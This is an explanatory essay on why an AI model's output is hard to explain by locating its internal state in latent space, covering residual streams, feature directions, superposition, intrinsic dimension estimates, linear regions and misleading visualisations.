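# Why it is hard to explain an AI model's output by locating its internal state in latent space

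## What a latent space is, and what it means to locate a model in one

The latent space of a neural network is the set of all values that its internal activations at a given layer could take. Activations are the numbers that the network computes between its input and its output. A large language model, the kind of network behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, computes several thousand of them at every layer for every piece of text. Like map coordinates, these numbers mark one point in a space, but this space has several thousand dimensions. What the model writes next depends on where its points lie, so people sometimes explain an answer by saying where the model "was" at the time, such as in a region for medical advice or role-play. Testing whether such explanations are true is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its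 behaviour.

The term "latent space" comes from autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a short code and rebuild the input from it, and from image generators that turn points in a space of such codes into pictures. Writers on language models have borrowed it for the vectors inside the model, which is the sense used here. ICLR Blogposts' *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* uses it this way for GPT-2 and LLaMa. Designers deliberately give an autoencoder's code fewer dimensions than its input, sometimes few enough to plot on paper, whereas a language model's internal vectors have many dimensions throughout the model.

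### From text to the next word

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. For Qwen3-32B, an open model used here as the example, the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the size of this list as 151,669 tokens. The model looks up each token's starting vector of 5,120 numbers in a table learned in training, then passes the vectors through 64 layers.

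Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, so the vector at "bank" can pick up information from the word "river" earlier in the sentence. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a learned matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second learned matrix to return it to the original length. A neuron, in the strict sense, is one entry in the longer list.

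Neither part replaces the vector it works on. Each adds its result:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

Here h(ℓ) is the vector at one token position after layer ℓ. It equals the starting vector plus everything that the attention and MLP parts have added so far. This running vector is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) set out this view of the transformer, the design that nearly all current language models share, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The formula omits normalisation, which rescales the vector before each part uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also omit it in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, reasoning that most of its effect can be folded into the neighbouring weights.

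An activation vector is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. It is a point in latent space, and "the model's internal state" usually refers to one such point or a collection of them.

After the last layer, the model takes the vector at the final token, normalises it, and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The product is a list of scores, or logits, one per possible next token. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If a vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Ormerod (2026) notes in *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* that the network itself does not output a single prediction. In ordinary use,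 the software around it draws one token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

The model's state determines the probability of each possible next token, and the token is then sampled, so two runs in exactly the same state can produce different tokens. A 200-token answer also comes from 200 successive final vectors, so anyone who describes where the model was in latent space during the answer needs to specify which vectors they mean or how they averaged them.

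### Nothing is hidden, only unread

Anyone who has a model's weights can record its internal state. For a text of 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 English words, a model with 64 layers and a width of 5,120 produces 1,000 × 64 × 5,120 = 327,680,000 residual-stream numbers, counting one vector per token at the output of each layer. At two bytes per number, the recording takes up about 655 megabytes, which is small enough to store on a phone.

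Published figures for the width of Qwen3-32B disagree, but the number of weights shows that it is 5,120. The Qwen Team's report lists 64 layers and no width. ApX, a site that collects model specifications, gives a width of 5,120, but it also gives 60 layers, which contradicts the developer. Ormerod's table gives 8,192, which is probably the combined size of the attention heads rather than the width of the residual stream, since the model has 64 heads with 128 numbers in each. With a width of 5,120 and the MLP size of 25,600 that ApX lists, the model's matrices add up to 32.76 billion weights, exactly the total in Ormerod's table. With a width of 8,192, the MLPs alone would need about 40 billion.

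Researchers routinely make recordings of this kind. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) ran three open models once over each question and candidate answer, and saved the residual stream at every layer for every token. It wrote nothing back into the models, so the recording did not affect their computation. Saving the neuron activations as well would add another 1.6 billion numbers for the same 1,000 tokens in Qwen3-32B.

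Thomas Fel, who studies vision models, prefers the term "glass box" to the usual "black box". In Harvard University's *‘A beautiful puzzle’* he explains, "We can see it, we just don't know what it means yet." But only people who have the weights can see inside the model. A customer who uses a closed model through a website gets the text but none of the activations, and has to take the developer's word for any statement about them.

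The recording of a 1,000-token run contains 64,000 points, one for each token at each layer. Locating the model therefore requires choosing a layer and a token, and different choices can give different locations.

### Features, directions and the linear representation hypothesis

A list of 5,120 coordinates locates a state exactly, but nobody can get an explanation from the list alone. Explaining the state requires connecting the numbers to properties that people can name or at least test for. A feature is a property of this kind, of either the input or the model's own processing, that the activations encode. "This text is in French" may be one feature, while others may have no human name.

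Barez and colleagues use the word for the geometric structure that carries the property, not the property itself, and they set two conditions. The structure has to predict when the concept is present, and changing it has to change the associated behaviour. The conditions are worth keeping under either usage, since a pattern in the activations can track French text simply because the French texts in the sample were also longer.

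A direction is a line through latent space, and researchers suppose that the strength of a feature varies along it. The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a toy network of three neurons. A researcher runs texts about cats through it, averages the activations and gets [0.8, 0, 0.35]. The line from zero through that point is the candidate cat direction. Suppose a new text gives [0.4, 0.9, 0.2]. To measure the strength of "cat" in it, the researcher scales the cat vector to length 1, which makes it about [0.92, 0, 0.40], multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and adds the results to get 0.37 + 0 + 0.08 = 0.45. The average cat text scores 0.87, so the new text scores about half as high. Its large middle number has no effect because the cat vector has a zero there. In a real model the sum has thousands of terms, and researchers usually subtract the average over other texts first, since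 the direction would otherwise also reflect what all texts have in common.

The linear representation hypothesis generalises the toy example: features are directions, and their strengths add. In symbols,

h(x) ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where h(x) is the activation vector for input x, each φ is the fixed direction of one feature, and each α is that feature's strength on this input. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) states it the same way, as a weighted sum of feature vectors. In its strong version the hypothesis covers all concepts, and in its weak version only some.

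If the strong version held, a location would reduce to a list of feature strengths, and each feature could be measured the same way everywhere in the space. The vector for a French contract would be the sum of the "French" direction, the "contract" direction, and the directions for its other features, and "French" could be measured there just as it would be in a French recipe. If the strong version doesn't hold, the same measurement can mean different things in different parts of the space.

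The evidence favours the weak version. Early support came from word vectors: subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Barez and colleagues cite later support: simple linear classifiers recover many properties from activations, adding a single direction to the activations can shift behaviour in the expected way, and sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions, find many that people can interpret. But all these methods look for directions, so their successes show only that some concepts have a usable direction. There are also counterexamples. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) cites a transformer trained on the output of a simple random process with hidden states. The transformer represents the probabilities of the next token in a fractal pattern, which needs more than one dimension.

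Barez and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law. It can also be hard to refute. One commenter on the LessWrong post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* observes that defenders of the hypothesis can always rescue it by making the word "feature" vaguer. For someone explaining a particular output, linearity is therefore an assumption to test for the feature in question.

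### What "region" can mean

Suppose a model declines to state the maximum dose of a painkiller, and someone explains that "the model was in its medical-caution region." This explanation could mean at least three things, each requiring a different map of the latent space.

Locating a model's state may mean identifying its neighbourhood, for example by showing that the state lay close to those that other medical questions produce. This requires a large stock of recorded states with their texts, a measure of distance, and evidence that the model treats nearby points alike. The choice of measure affects which patterns are visible. An ICLR Blogposts article found that vectors at the first token of a text are far longer than the others in the middle layers of GPT-2 and LLaMa. With ordinary distance, those few vectors can obscure every other pattern in a plot, while a measure that compares only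 angles ignores their length. The article also found a clear separation across the middle layers between the outputs of attention and MLP components. That grouping is real, but it shows which type of component produced a vector and gives no information about whether the vector relates to painkillers.

The sentence may instead mean that a set of features is active, such as "drug dosage", "risk of harm" and "refusal". With one feature and a threshold t, the region is every vector h whose reading φ·h exceeds t, which is all the space on one side of a flat boundary. With three features, it is the overlap of three such half-spaces. Two vectors in the region can still lie far apart, because they may differ in everything else. Here the map has to be a dictionary that gives a direction for each feature, a rule for when the feature counts as active, and a measure of how much of the vector the dictionary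 leaves out. The readings are noisier when features share dimensions (superposition).

In the broadest reading, locating a model means identifying a mode that persists over many tokens, such as a character the model is playing. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) locates a model's default assistant character this way, using activations averaged over whole responses. On this reading, the model was playing a careful clinician when it declined to give the dose. Mapping modes requires a collection of known modes to compare against, a measure of how far a state is from each, and evidence that the mode predicts what the model does on new texts. Even a good map would leave much of a single answer unexplained, since a careful clinician can decline in many ways, or give the dose with a warning.

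Evidence for one reading does not support another. For example, the state may lie near those of other medical questions only because the questions are all laid out as short factual queries, with no feature for risk active in any of the states.

A part of latent space is "unmapped" if nobody has a tested description of what the model does there, even if the model passes through it on every run and researchers have a complete recording of it. A plausible label doesn't make it mapped until someone has checked the label against new inputs or by intervening on the model's internal state. Whether it is mapped also depends on the kind of map. For example, researchers may know which character a state belongs to but not which features make it up.

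### The task, in steps

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the reverse engineering of a network into breaking it into parts, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. If a description fails, the researcher goes back and changes the parts or the description. Explaining one output by its location takes the same work, in somewhat smaller steps:

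1. Size the space, to find out whether recorded examples could ever cover it.
2. Choose the units of the map, neurons or directions.
3. Build the map from recorded activations, and measure what it misses.
4. Check whether the features on it belong to the model or to the method that found them.
5. Read the state in question off the map and put it into words.
6. Test cause, by changing the state and seeing whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

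## Why the space cannot be mapped by sampling it

A map made of recorded states locates a new state by its nearest neighbours, so it only works if the recordings include a state close to every point that matters. Each state in Qwen3-32B has 5,120 coordinates, which is too many for recordings to cover the whole space.

Suppose a researcher divides every axis at zero, so that each coordinate counts only as positive or negative. One axis gives two cells, two axes give four, and 5,120 axes give 2⁵¹²⁰, or about 10¹⁵⁴¹. A large training corpus holds perhaps 10¹³ tokens. Even if every token's vector fell in a different cell, the corpus would occupy only about one cell in 10¹⁵²⁸. That many tokens could fill every cell of a space with at most 43 dimensions.

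These cells are also very coarse. Two random vectors in the same cell agree on all 5,120 signs, yet they typically point about 50 degrees apart. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for finer divisions. If each coordinate runs from −R to R, and values less than δ apart are indistinguishable, a space of d dimensions has at most (1 + 2R/δ)ᵈ distinguishable points. With ten distinguishable values per coordinate, the limit for 5,120 dimensions is 10⁵¹²⁰.

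### Room for nearly perpendicular directions

A researcher could list directions instead of cells. A space of 5,120 dimensions has room for only 5,120 mutually perpendicular directions, but it has room for an enormous number that are nearly perpendicular.

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. If we pick two random vectors of length 1 and rotate the axes so that one vector lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's 5,120 coordinates add up to 1, and because its direction is random, each square averages 1/5120. The typical size of the cosine is therefore 1/√5120, or about 0.014, so the two vectors are typically within one degree of perpendicular.

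How many directions can keep all their pairwise cosines between −ε and ε? A lower limit comes from drawing N directions at random:

1. In d dimensions, the chance that a given pair breaks the limit is at most 2 × exp(−dε²/2). This is a standard bound on how much of a high-dimensional sphere lies far from its equator.
2. There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs. The chance that at least one pair breaks the limit is no more than the sum of the separate chances (the "union bound"), which is less than N² × exp(−dε²/2).
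3. If N is no larger than exp(dε²/4), this sum is below 1. Some draws must then have no bad pair, so a suitable set of N directions exists.

At a width of 5,120 and ε = 0.1, the exponent dε²/4 is 12.8, which guarantees about 360,000 directions. At ε = 0.2, it is 51.2, which guarantees about 10²². These are lower bounds. For ε below about 0.08, the formula gives fewer directions than the 5,120 axes. Drawing directions one at a time and rejecting any too close to an earlier one roughly squares the guaranteed number. The newsletter essay *LLMs and Beyond* uses this method to get more than 10²⁰ directions in 4,096 dimensions with no cosine above 0.15.

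These figures measure how much room the space has, and don't show that any model has 360,000 features. A model also has to recover the strength of each feature after adding their vectors together, and Shi and colleagues point out that keeping every pair of vectors well separated doesn't guarantee that it can. Their example is three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If all three features are active at equal strength, their vectors cancel, as if none were active. Small overlaps can also add up. If ten other features are fully active and each has a cosine of 0.1 with the feature of interest, together they can add 1 to its reading, as much as the feature itself would add at full strength.

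Models can store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. A model's width therefore puts no useful limit on how many features a map would have to include, and a researcher who has found 100,000 feature directions can't tell from the geometry whether any remain.

### Linear regions

The number of cells would matter less if the model behaved the same way in most of them. Networks built from ReLUs are the easiest place to check this. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Here is a network with two inputs and three ReLU neurons:

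f(x, y) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − 2 × ReLU(x + y − 1)

The three neurons switch on at the lines x = 0, y = 0 and x + y = 1, which cut the plane into seven pieces. Three neurons can be on or off in eight combinations, but one can't occur here, since x + y can't exceed 1 when neither x nor y is positive. Within each piece the same neurons are on, so the network is a single linear function plus a constant.

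At the point (0.2, 0.3) the function is x + y, so raising x by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1. At (0.8, 0.9) the function is 2 − x − y, so raising x by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.1. The explanation "the output was high because x was high" is therefore right in the first piece but wrong in the second.

With more inputs, the pieces become polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes in many dimensions. Researchers call these pieces linear regions. They can also divide latent space, because the layers after a chosen point can be treated as a separate network whose input is the activation vector. Each linear region is then a set of states in which the output responds to small changes according to one fixed rule. A map of these regions would be very useful for explaining outputs.

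There can be far too many regions to list. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) gives a simple upper bound of 2ⁿ regions for a network with n ReLU neurons, because each neuron is either on or off. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million MLP neurons. If they were ReLUs, the upper bound would have about 493,000 digits.

Real networks can have far fewer regions than the ceiling, and the number depends heavily on depth. With one input, two ReLUs can compute a tent shape, 2 × ReLU(x) − 4 × ReLU(x − ½), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Feeding the result into a second copy gives two tents. Ten copies in a row give 512 tents, or 1,024 straight pieces, from only 20 neurons, whereas 20 neurons in a single layer give at most 21 pieces. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) proves more generally that the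 maximum number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers and polynomially with their width.

The tent network needs carefully chosen weights, though. According to *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), the average number of regions along a line through the input space grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. A short path from one state to another therefore tends to cross fewer regions than the ceiling allows. This doesn't make a full inventory possible, since a line covers only one dimension out of thousands. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives a method for counting the regions of a trained ReLU network exactly, but Serra and Ramalingam (2018), in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, call enumeration prohibitive and estimate the number by sampling on/off patterns.

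These results apply only loosely to language models. Qwen3's MLPs use a smooth function instead of the ReLU, and the softmax in attention is also smooth, so the model has no sharp boundaries to count. *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (2026) therefore studies a limit in which the smooth curves become flat pieces that meet at edges. The smooth expression T × log(exp(a/T) + exp(b/T)), for instance, approaches the larger of a and b as T shrinks towards 0. For a = 2 and b = 1, it is 2.31 at T = 1 and 2.00 at T = 0.1. The theory of linear regions applies again in this limit, but the resulting count describes an idealised version of the transformer. In the transformer itself, the effect of a small change varies gradually between states, so an explanation that holds at one state becomes less reliable with distance, with no sharp cutoff.

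### The part of the space that activations occupy

A model's states never go near most of the space, so its size alone doesn't rule out a map. If the states were spread evenly in all directions, the cosines between them would average zero. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) compared the final-token states of different passages in three models whose states have 4,096 dimensions. The average cosine was about 0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and about 0.8 in Pythia-6.9B. Part of this similarity may come from an offset common to all states, but that offset still confines them to a small part of the space.

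Researchers try to measure how small a part of latent space a model's internal states occupy by estimating their intrinsic dimension. The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of coordinates needed to describe them without losing much information. A point on a thread hanging in a room has three coordinates, but its distance along the thread is enough to locate it, so the thread's intrinsic dimension is 1.

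TwoNN, a common estimator of dimension, uses only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and its second nearest, r₂. If points are spread evenly in D dimensions, the probability that r₂/r₁ exceeds a value x is x⁻ᴰ. The median ratio is therefore 2 in one dimension, 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.00014 in 5,120. TwoNN estimates D from the observed ratios.

Estimates of intrinsic dimension are far below the models' widths. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peak values of about 19 to 22 in six models with widths from 768 to 2,048, and *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports 5 to 38 for widths from 768 to 4,096. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also reports values orders of magnitude below the width in six larger models,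 with 7 to 14 billion weights. Its estimates were highest for 100-word passages and lower for sentences of 8 to 18 words, so the kind of input affects the result.

If 20 coordinates were enough, 10¹³ tokens could supply a coarse map of the space, which is a strong objection to the calculation with 2⁵¹²⁰ cells. Cutting each coordinate in two would give about a million cells, with an average of about ten million points per cell. But a finer map would quickly run out of data, since cutting each coordinate into five parts would give about 95 trillion cells, more than the number of tokens.

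The estimates are also unreliable. Schulte and Rügamer tested TwoNN and a related estimator on shapes of known dimension and found that both greatly underestimate high dimensions, and that the error grows as the dimension rises. This is probably because the ratios above are so close to 1 at high dimensions that slight unevenness in the data can swamp the differences between them.

They also prove that the true intrinsic dimension can't increase from one layer to the next, as long as no layer stretches distances by more than some fixed factor. Such a layer can fold or flatten a sheet of points but can't turn it into a solid. Yet the estimates for all three language models rise in the early layers. Schulte and Rügamer trace the rise to near and far neighbours moving apart by similar amounts, which pushes the ratios towards 1 and the estimate up. They conclude that the estimates reflect how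 evenly the variation spreads over different directions rather than the number of coordinates.

Part of this disagreement is about scale. The strict definition of intrinsic dimension concerns infinitely small distances. By that definition, the states a model can reach from finite token sequences are isolated points with an intrinsic dimension of exactly zero, and the same is true of dots that clearly trace out a sheet of paper. A researcher mapping the sheet cares about the distances between the dots, and the theorem gives less guidance at that scale.

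The choice of sample matters just as much. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) first compared nouns with prepositions in Qwen3-8B, using 10,000 samples of each. Nouns had the higher intrinsic dimension in nearly every layer, but the noun sample contained more than 2,600 different words and the preposition sample only about 43. When both samples had 25 words, with 400 examples of each word, prepositions had the higher intrinsic dimension.

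The reversal happens because the vectors for one word in different contexts cluster together. When the sample has many examples of each word, the neighbours the estimator uses all come from the same cluster, so it measures how one word's vectors vary with context. When there are few examples of each word, the neighbours come from other words, so the estimator measures how the vocabulary is spread out. For N samples and a neighbourhood of k points, the switch begins when the sample contains N/k different words, which is about 78 for 10,000 samples and 128 neighbours. Osman and colleagues confirmed this formula in eight models.

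The clusters also affect explanations of a state that rely on its neighbours. In the early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B, nearly all of a state's closest neighbours came from text that ended in the same word. A state recorded at the word "dose" may therefore lie near other states recorded at "dose", whether its text is about painkillers or fertiliser.

Other measures of dimension don't settle how many coordinates a map needs, because they measure different properties. A coiled spring is a single curve, with an intrinsic dimension of 1, but its points vary along three axes, so the rank of their covariance matrix is 3. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) warns that such measures need not agree. The evidence supports the claim that real states are heavily concentrated, but not a figure of 20 or any other specific number of coordinates.

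### Inputs that no sample contains

A sample of ordinary text contains mostly common states and can miss rare ones entirely. If a kind of state occurs in a fraction p of texts, a sample of N texts misses it with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Osman and colleagues used 10,000 samples, as did Schulte and Rügamer. A sample of that size has a 90 per cent chance of missing a kind of state that occurs once in 100,000 texts. A billion samples have the same chance of missing one that occurs once in ten billion. Both studies also sampled only Wikipedia articles, which contain few customer-service chats or attempts to trick a chatbot.

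New combinations are even harder to cover. Suppose a model had only 1,000 features, with 20 active at a time. There would be about 3 × 10⁴¹ possible sets of active features, so any corpus would miss nearly all of them.

This second gap may be less serious than it looks, because if the linear representation hypothesis holds, a researcher can measure each feature separately without having seen the combination before. But the hypothesis doesn't help with a feature that the sample never contained, because nobody has found its direction, and a dictionary of features learned from the same sample will lack it too. Unusual outputs, which are often the ones people want explained, are more likely than most to involve such a feature.

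### Two-dimensional pictures

Many claims about where a model's internal state lies in latent space come with a scatter plot. To draw one, researchers have to reduce thousands of coordinates to two. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most and keeps the first two. The plot doesn't show differences along the other directions. For example, a vector along the third direction and a vector along the fourth are perpendicular, but both appear at the centre of the plot.

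The choice of directions to plot can make a pattern appear or vanish. ICLR Blogposts reduced LLaMa's states to six PCA directions and plotted all 15 pairs. In plots of the leading directions, states from early positions in the text formed a long tail that led into a dense cloud. In plots of the last few directions, the same states formed a shapeless cloud. The plots also showed averages over many texts, which removes differences between texts, so they can show how position affects the states but not where the model's state was during a particular answer.

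UMAP instead links each point to its near neighbours and then looks for a flat layout that keeps linked points together. Distances between groups in the layout can be misleading. In the same article's plots of LLaMa, one stray point came from a full stop in a recipe, and others came from a vertical bar in a different text. UMAP put the full stop and one of the vertical bars in practically the same spot, although their vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.08. In three of six runs, stray points squeezed the rest of the data into a smaller area, and a full day of adjusting the settings didn't fix this. The separation between attention and MLP outputs still appeared in every run. A pattern that recurs across runs is more trustworthy than the position of any single point, but explaining one output by its location depends on the position of a single point.

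Even exact calculations in the full space can produce patterns unrelated to the model. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) studied the vectors that the model Gemma-2B uses to score possible next tokens. They reported that categories such as kinds of animal form polytopes, and that levels of a hierarchy are perpendicular. For example, the step from "animal" to "mammal" is at right angles to the vector for "animal".

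The LessWrong post *intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* repeated the analysis on emotions and on five nonsense categories of about 100 unrelated objects each, none of which should show these patterns. Joy and sadness came out nearly perpendicular, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions, and the nonsense categories formed polytopes as neat as those of the animals. The patterns also appeared when random numbers replaced the trained vectors.

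One cause is whitening, which rescales the token vectors so that they vary equally in all directions. This makes them as close to perpendicular as the space allows. Suppose the vectors for tokens a, b and c have length 1 and are exactly perpendicular, and let an invented category be their average, M. Then M·a and M·M are both 1/3, so M·(a − M) is zero. The vector from the category to its member is therefore perpendicular to the category, whatever the tokens mean. Gemma-2B has more tokens than dimensions (2,048), so the result holds only approximately, with errors of around 1/√2048, or 0.02.

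Separate categories also get separate polytopes by default, because of their geometry. A polytope consists of all the weighted averages of its corner points. If it has fewer corners than the space has dimensions, it fills only a thin slice of the space, and a random point has essentially no chance of falling inside it.

The critique shows that these patterns are no evidence for a hierarchy of animals in Gemma-2B, though the model may still have one. To count as evidence, the patterns would have to weaken when a researcher shuffles the categories or uses random vectors. Cosines also need a baseline, which should come from the model's own states. A cosine of 0.1 looks like a strong connection when compared with random directions at a width of 5,120, where it is about seven times the typical size, but between two states of Pythia-6.9B, where the average is about 0.8, it would mean that they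 are unusually far apart.

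## Choosing the unit of the map: neurons or directions

Recorded states can't cover latent space, so a map has to describe it using parts that can be combined to represent unrecorded states too. Researchers have to choose these parts before labelling anything. The main candidates are neurons, which come with the model, and directions, which researchers have to find. Anyone with the weights can check that "neuron 4,117 in layer 30 was strongly active", but this explains an answer only if someone can describe what the neuron means. If the explanation is instead that "the 'drug dosage' direction was strongly active", the meaning is already in the label, and researchers have to show that the direction does represent drug dosage.

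Labelling single coordinates makes sense only in some parts of a model. Suppose a researcher multiplies every vector in the residual stream by an invertible matrix, and adjusts the weights that read from the stream by the inverse. Normalisation aside, the model's outputs stay the same even though every coordinate has changed, so no single coordinate had a special meaning. Elhage, Hume and colleagues make this argument for word vectors in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They call a set of axes a privileged basis if something in the architecture sets those axes apart.

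Inside the MLP, the nonlinear function creates a privileged basis, meaning that the axes matter, and those axes are the neurons. For example, a ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Elhage and colleagues add that a privileged basis makes it possible for features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it.

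### The cat-and-car neuron

Early interpretability researchers usually studied InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. *Zoom In* (2020), by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, describes a neuron in it that responds to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*). Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. When this neuron is active, a map made of neuron labels can place the network's state only at "cat or car".

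Other neurons in the same network had clear meanings, such as curves at a particular angle. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that such neurons seemed to be rare in large language models, and they offered superposition as the explanation. On this hypothesis, a network has more useful features than neurons, so training spreads the features over nearly perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons. Each neuron then takes part in several features.

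### A network with known features

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real model, so Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on a small network with features that they had made up:

1. Each input x is a list of n feature strengths. Each strength is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1.
2. A matrix W compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n: h = Wx. Column i of W is the direction of feature i.
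3. The network tries to rebuild the list: x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a learned offset.
4. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss, L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

One experiment used 20 features and 5 dimensions. Each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before, so the last was about a thousandth as important as the first. When every feature was nonzero on every input, the network gave each of the five most important features its own dimension and dropped the other 15. As the features became sparser, it stored more than five. The less important features were the first to share dimensions, initially in pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions, then in other arrangements as sparsity rose. A version without the ReLU kept only the top five at every level of sparsity. The results looked similar with 80 features and 20 dimensions.

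A single opposite pair shows why sparsity matters. Let h = x₁ − x₂, and read the features back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only one feature is on, it comes back exactly. If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0.5, then h is 0.3 and the readings are 0.3 and 0, so both are too low by 0.5. In general, both readings are too low by the smaller of the two strengths. If each feature is on with probability p, the average squared error for the pair is p²/3.

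The alternative is to store only x₁ and always guess the average of x₂, which gives an error of p/3 − p²/4. With p = 1, sharing gives a larger error (0.333 against 0.083). With p = 0.05, its error is about 19 times smaller (0.0008 against 0.016), because the two features are rarely active together. The errors are equal at p = 4/7.

Elhage and colleagues conclude that networks exhibit superposition in at least some regimes, but say it is very unclear what generalises to real networks. Their network also differs from the neurons it was supposed to explain. It applies the ReLU to the output, while the m numbers in the middle pass through no nonlinear function, so those numbers resemble the residual stream more than a layer of neurons.

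### Three features in a plane

Three feature directions, φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃, can lie in a plane, each of length 1 and 120 degrees from the other two. We read a feature by taking the same sum of products as for the cat direction earlier, then applying a ReLU. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so a feature at full strength lowers the sum for each of the other two by 0.5.

| Features on, at strength 1 | Point | Readings for features 1, 2 and 3 |
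|---|---|---|
| 1 | φ₁ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | −φ₃ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | zero | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature on, the ReLU removes the two negative readings, which leaves exactly the right answer. With features 1 and 2 on, each reads at half its true strength, and the point is exactly where "minus feature 3" would be. With all three on, the features cancel and the point is the same as when none is on, which is the limit on packing described earlier.

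The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three strengths doesn't move the point. Strengths of (1, 1, 0), (1.5, 1.5, 0.5) and (0, 0, −1) all give the same point, so someone who knows the exact position and all three directions still can't tell which features were active.

They can if they assume that strengths are never negative and that as few features as possible are on. Then (1, 1, 0) is the only answer, and this method recovers any pair of features at their true strengths. Sparsity alone would select (0, 0, −1), which involves just one feature. But the sparsity assumption can be wrong on a given input. If the true strengths were (1, 1, 0.4), the method would return (0.6, 0.6, 0), and the mistake couldn't be detected from the point alone.

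How often this happens depends on how sparse the features are. If each of the three is active independently 5 per cent of the time, two or more are active in about 5 per cent of the cases where any is, and all three in fewer than one in a thousand. An explanation that infers active features from a location in latent space relies on an assumption, stated or not, about how often features are active together.

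### What different readouts can recover

The simple readout and the search for the sparsest answer started from the same point, but the readout returned halves and the search returned the exact strengths. How much we can learn about a vector's features therefore depends on the decoder, the method for reading their strengths from the vector. Shi and colleagues organise the theory of superposition around this dependence.

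Their smallest case is the pair of features in one dimension. The best linear decoder, which can only scale h and add a constant, explains half of each feature's variance, because h mixes the two equally. With a ReLU, the share approaches 100 per cent as the features become sparser. For the opposite pair above, it is about 97 per cent when each feature is on 5 per cent of the time, and 99.5 per cent when each is on 1 per cent of the time.

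The gap widens when many features are active at once. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that reads back every combination of active features needs a width nearly proportional to the square of the number active. Sparse optimization, which searches for the fewest active features that would produce the vector, can work with a width proportional to the number active, apart from a logarithmic factor. Ignoring the constants in these formulas, a width of 5,120 dimensions with a million possible features would let the linear map read back about 70 active features at once, and sparse optimization roughly 700.

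A researcher can search a recorded vector for features for as long as they like, but the model's next layer can apply only matrix multiplications and fairly simple nonlinear functions to it. Some features that a researcher can recover may therefore be of no use to the model.

Shi and colleagues also distinguish superposition from polysemantic neurons, though people often treat them as the same thing. For example, two neurons can represent two features if neuron A carries (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and neuron B carries (f₁ − f₂)/√2. Both neurons respond to both features, so both look polysemantic. But the features' directions are perpendicular, so a linear decoder recovers each feature perfectly. The neurons are hard to read because the features are rotated relative to them, even though there are enough dimensions for both features. So the cat-and-car neuron alone doesn't prove superposition, even if its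 meanings are unrelated.

### Cammarata's rereading

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, argued that he and his colleagues had misread the evidence. He claims that neurons in trained networks mostly have describable meanings, and that researchers can study them without first training a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to untangle them. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

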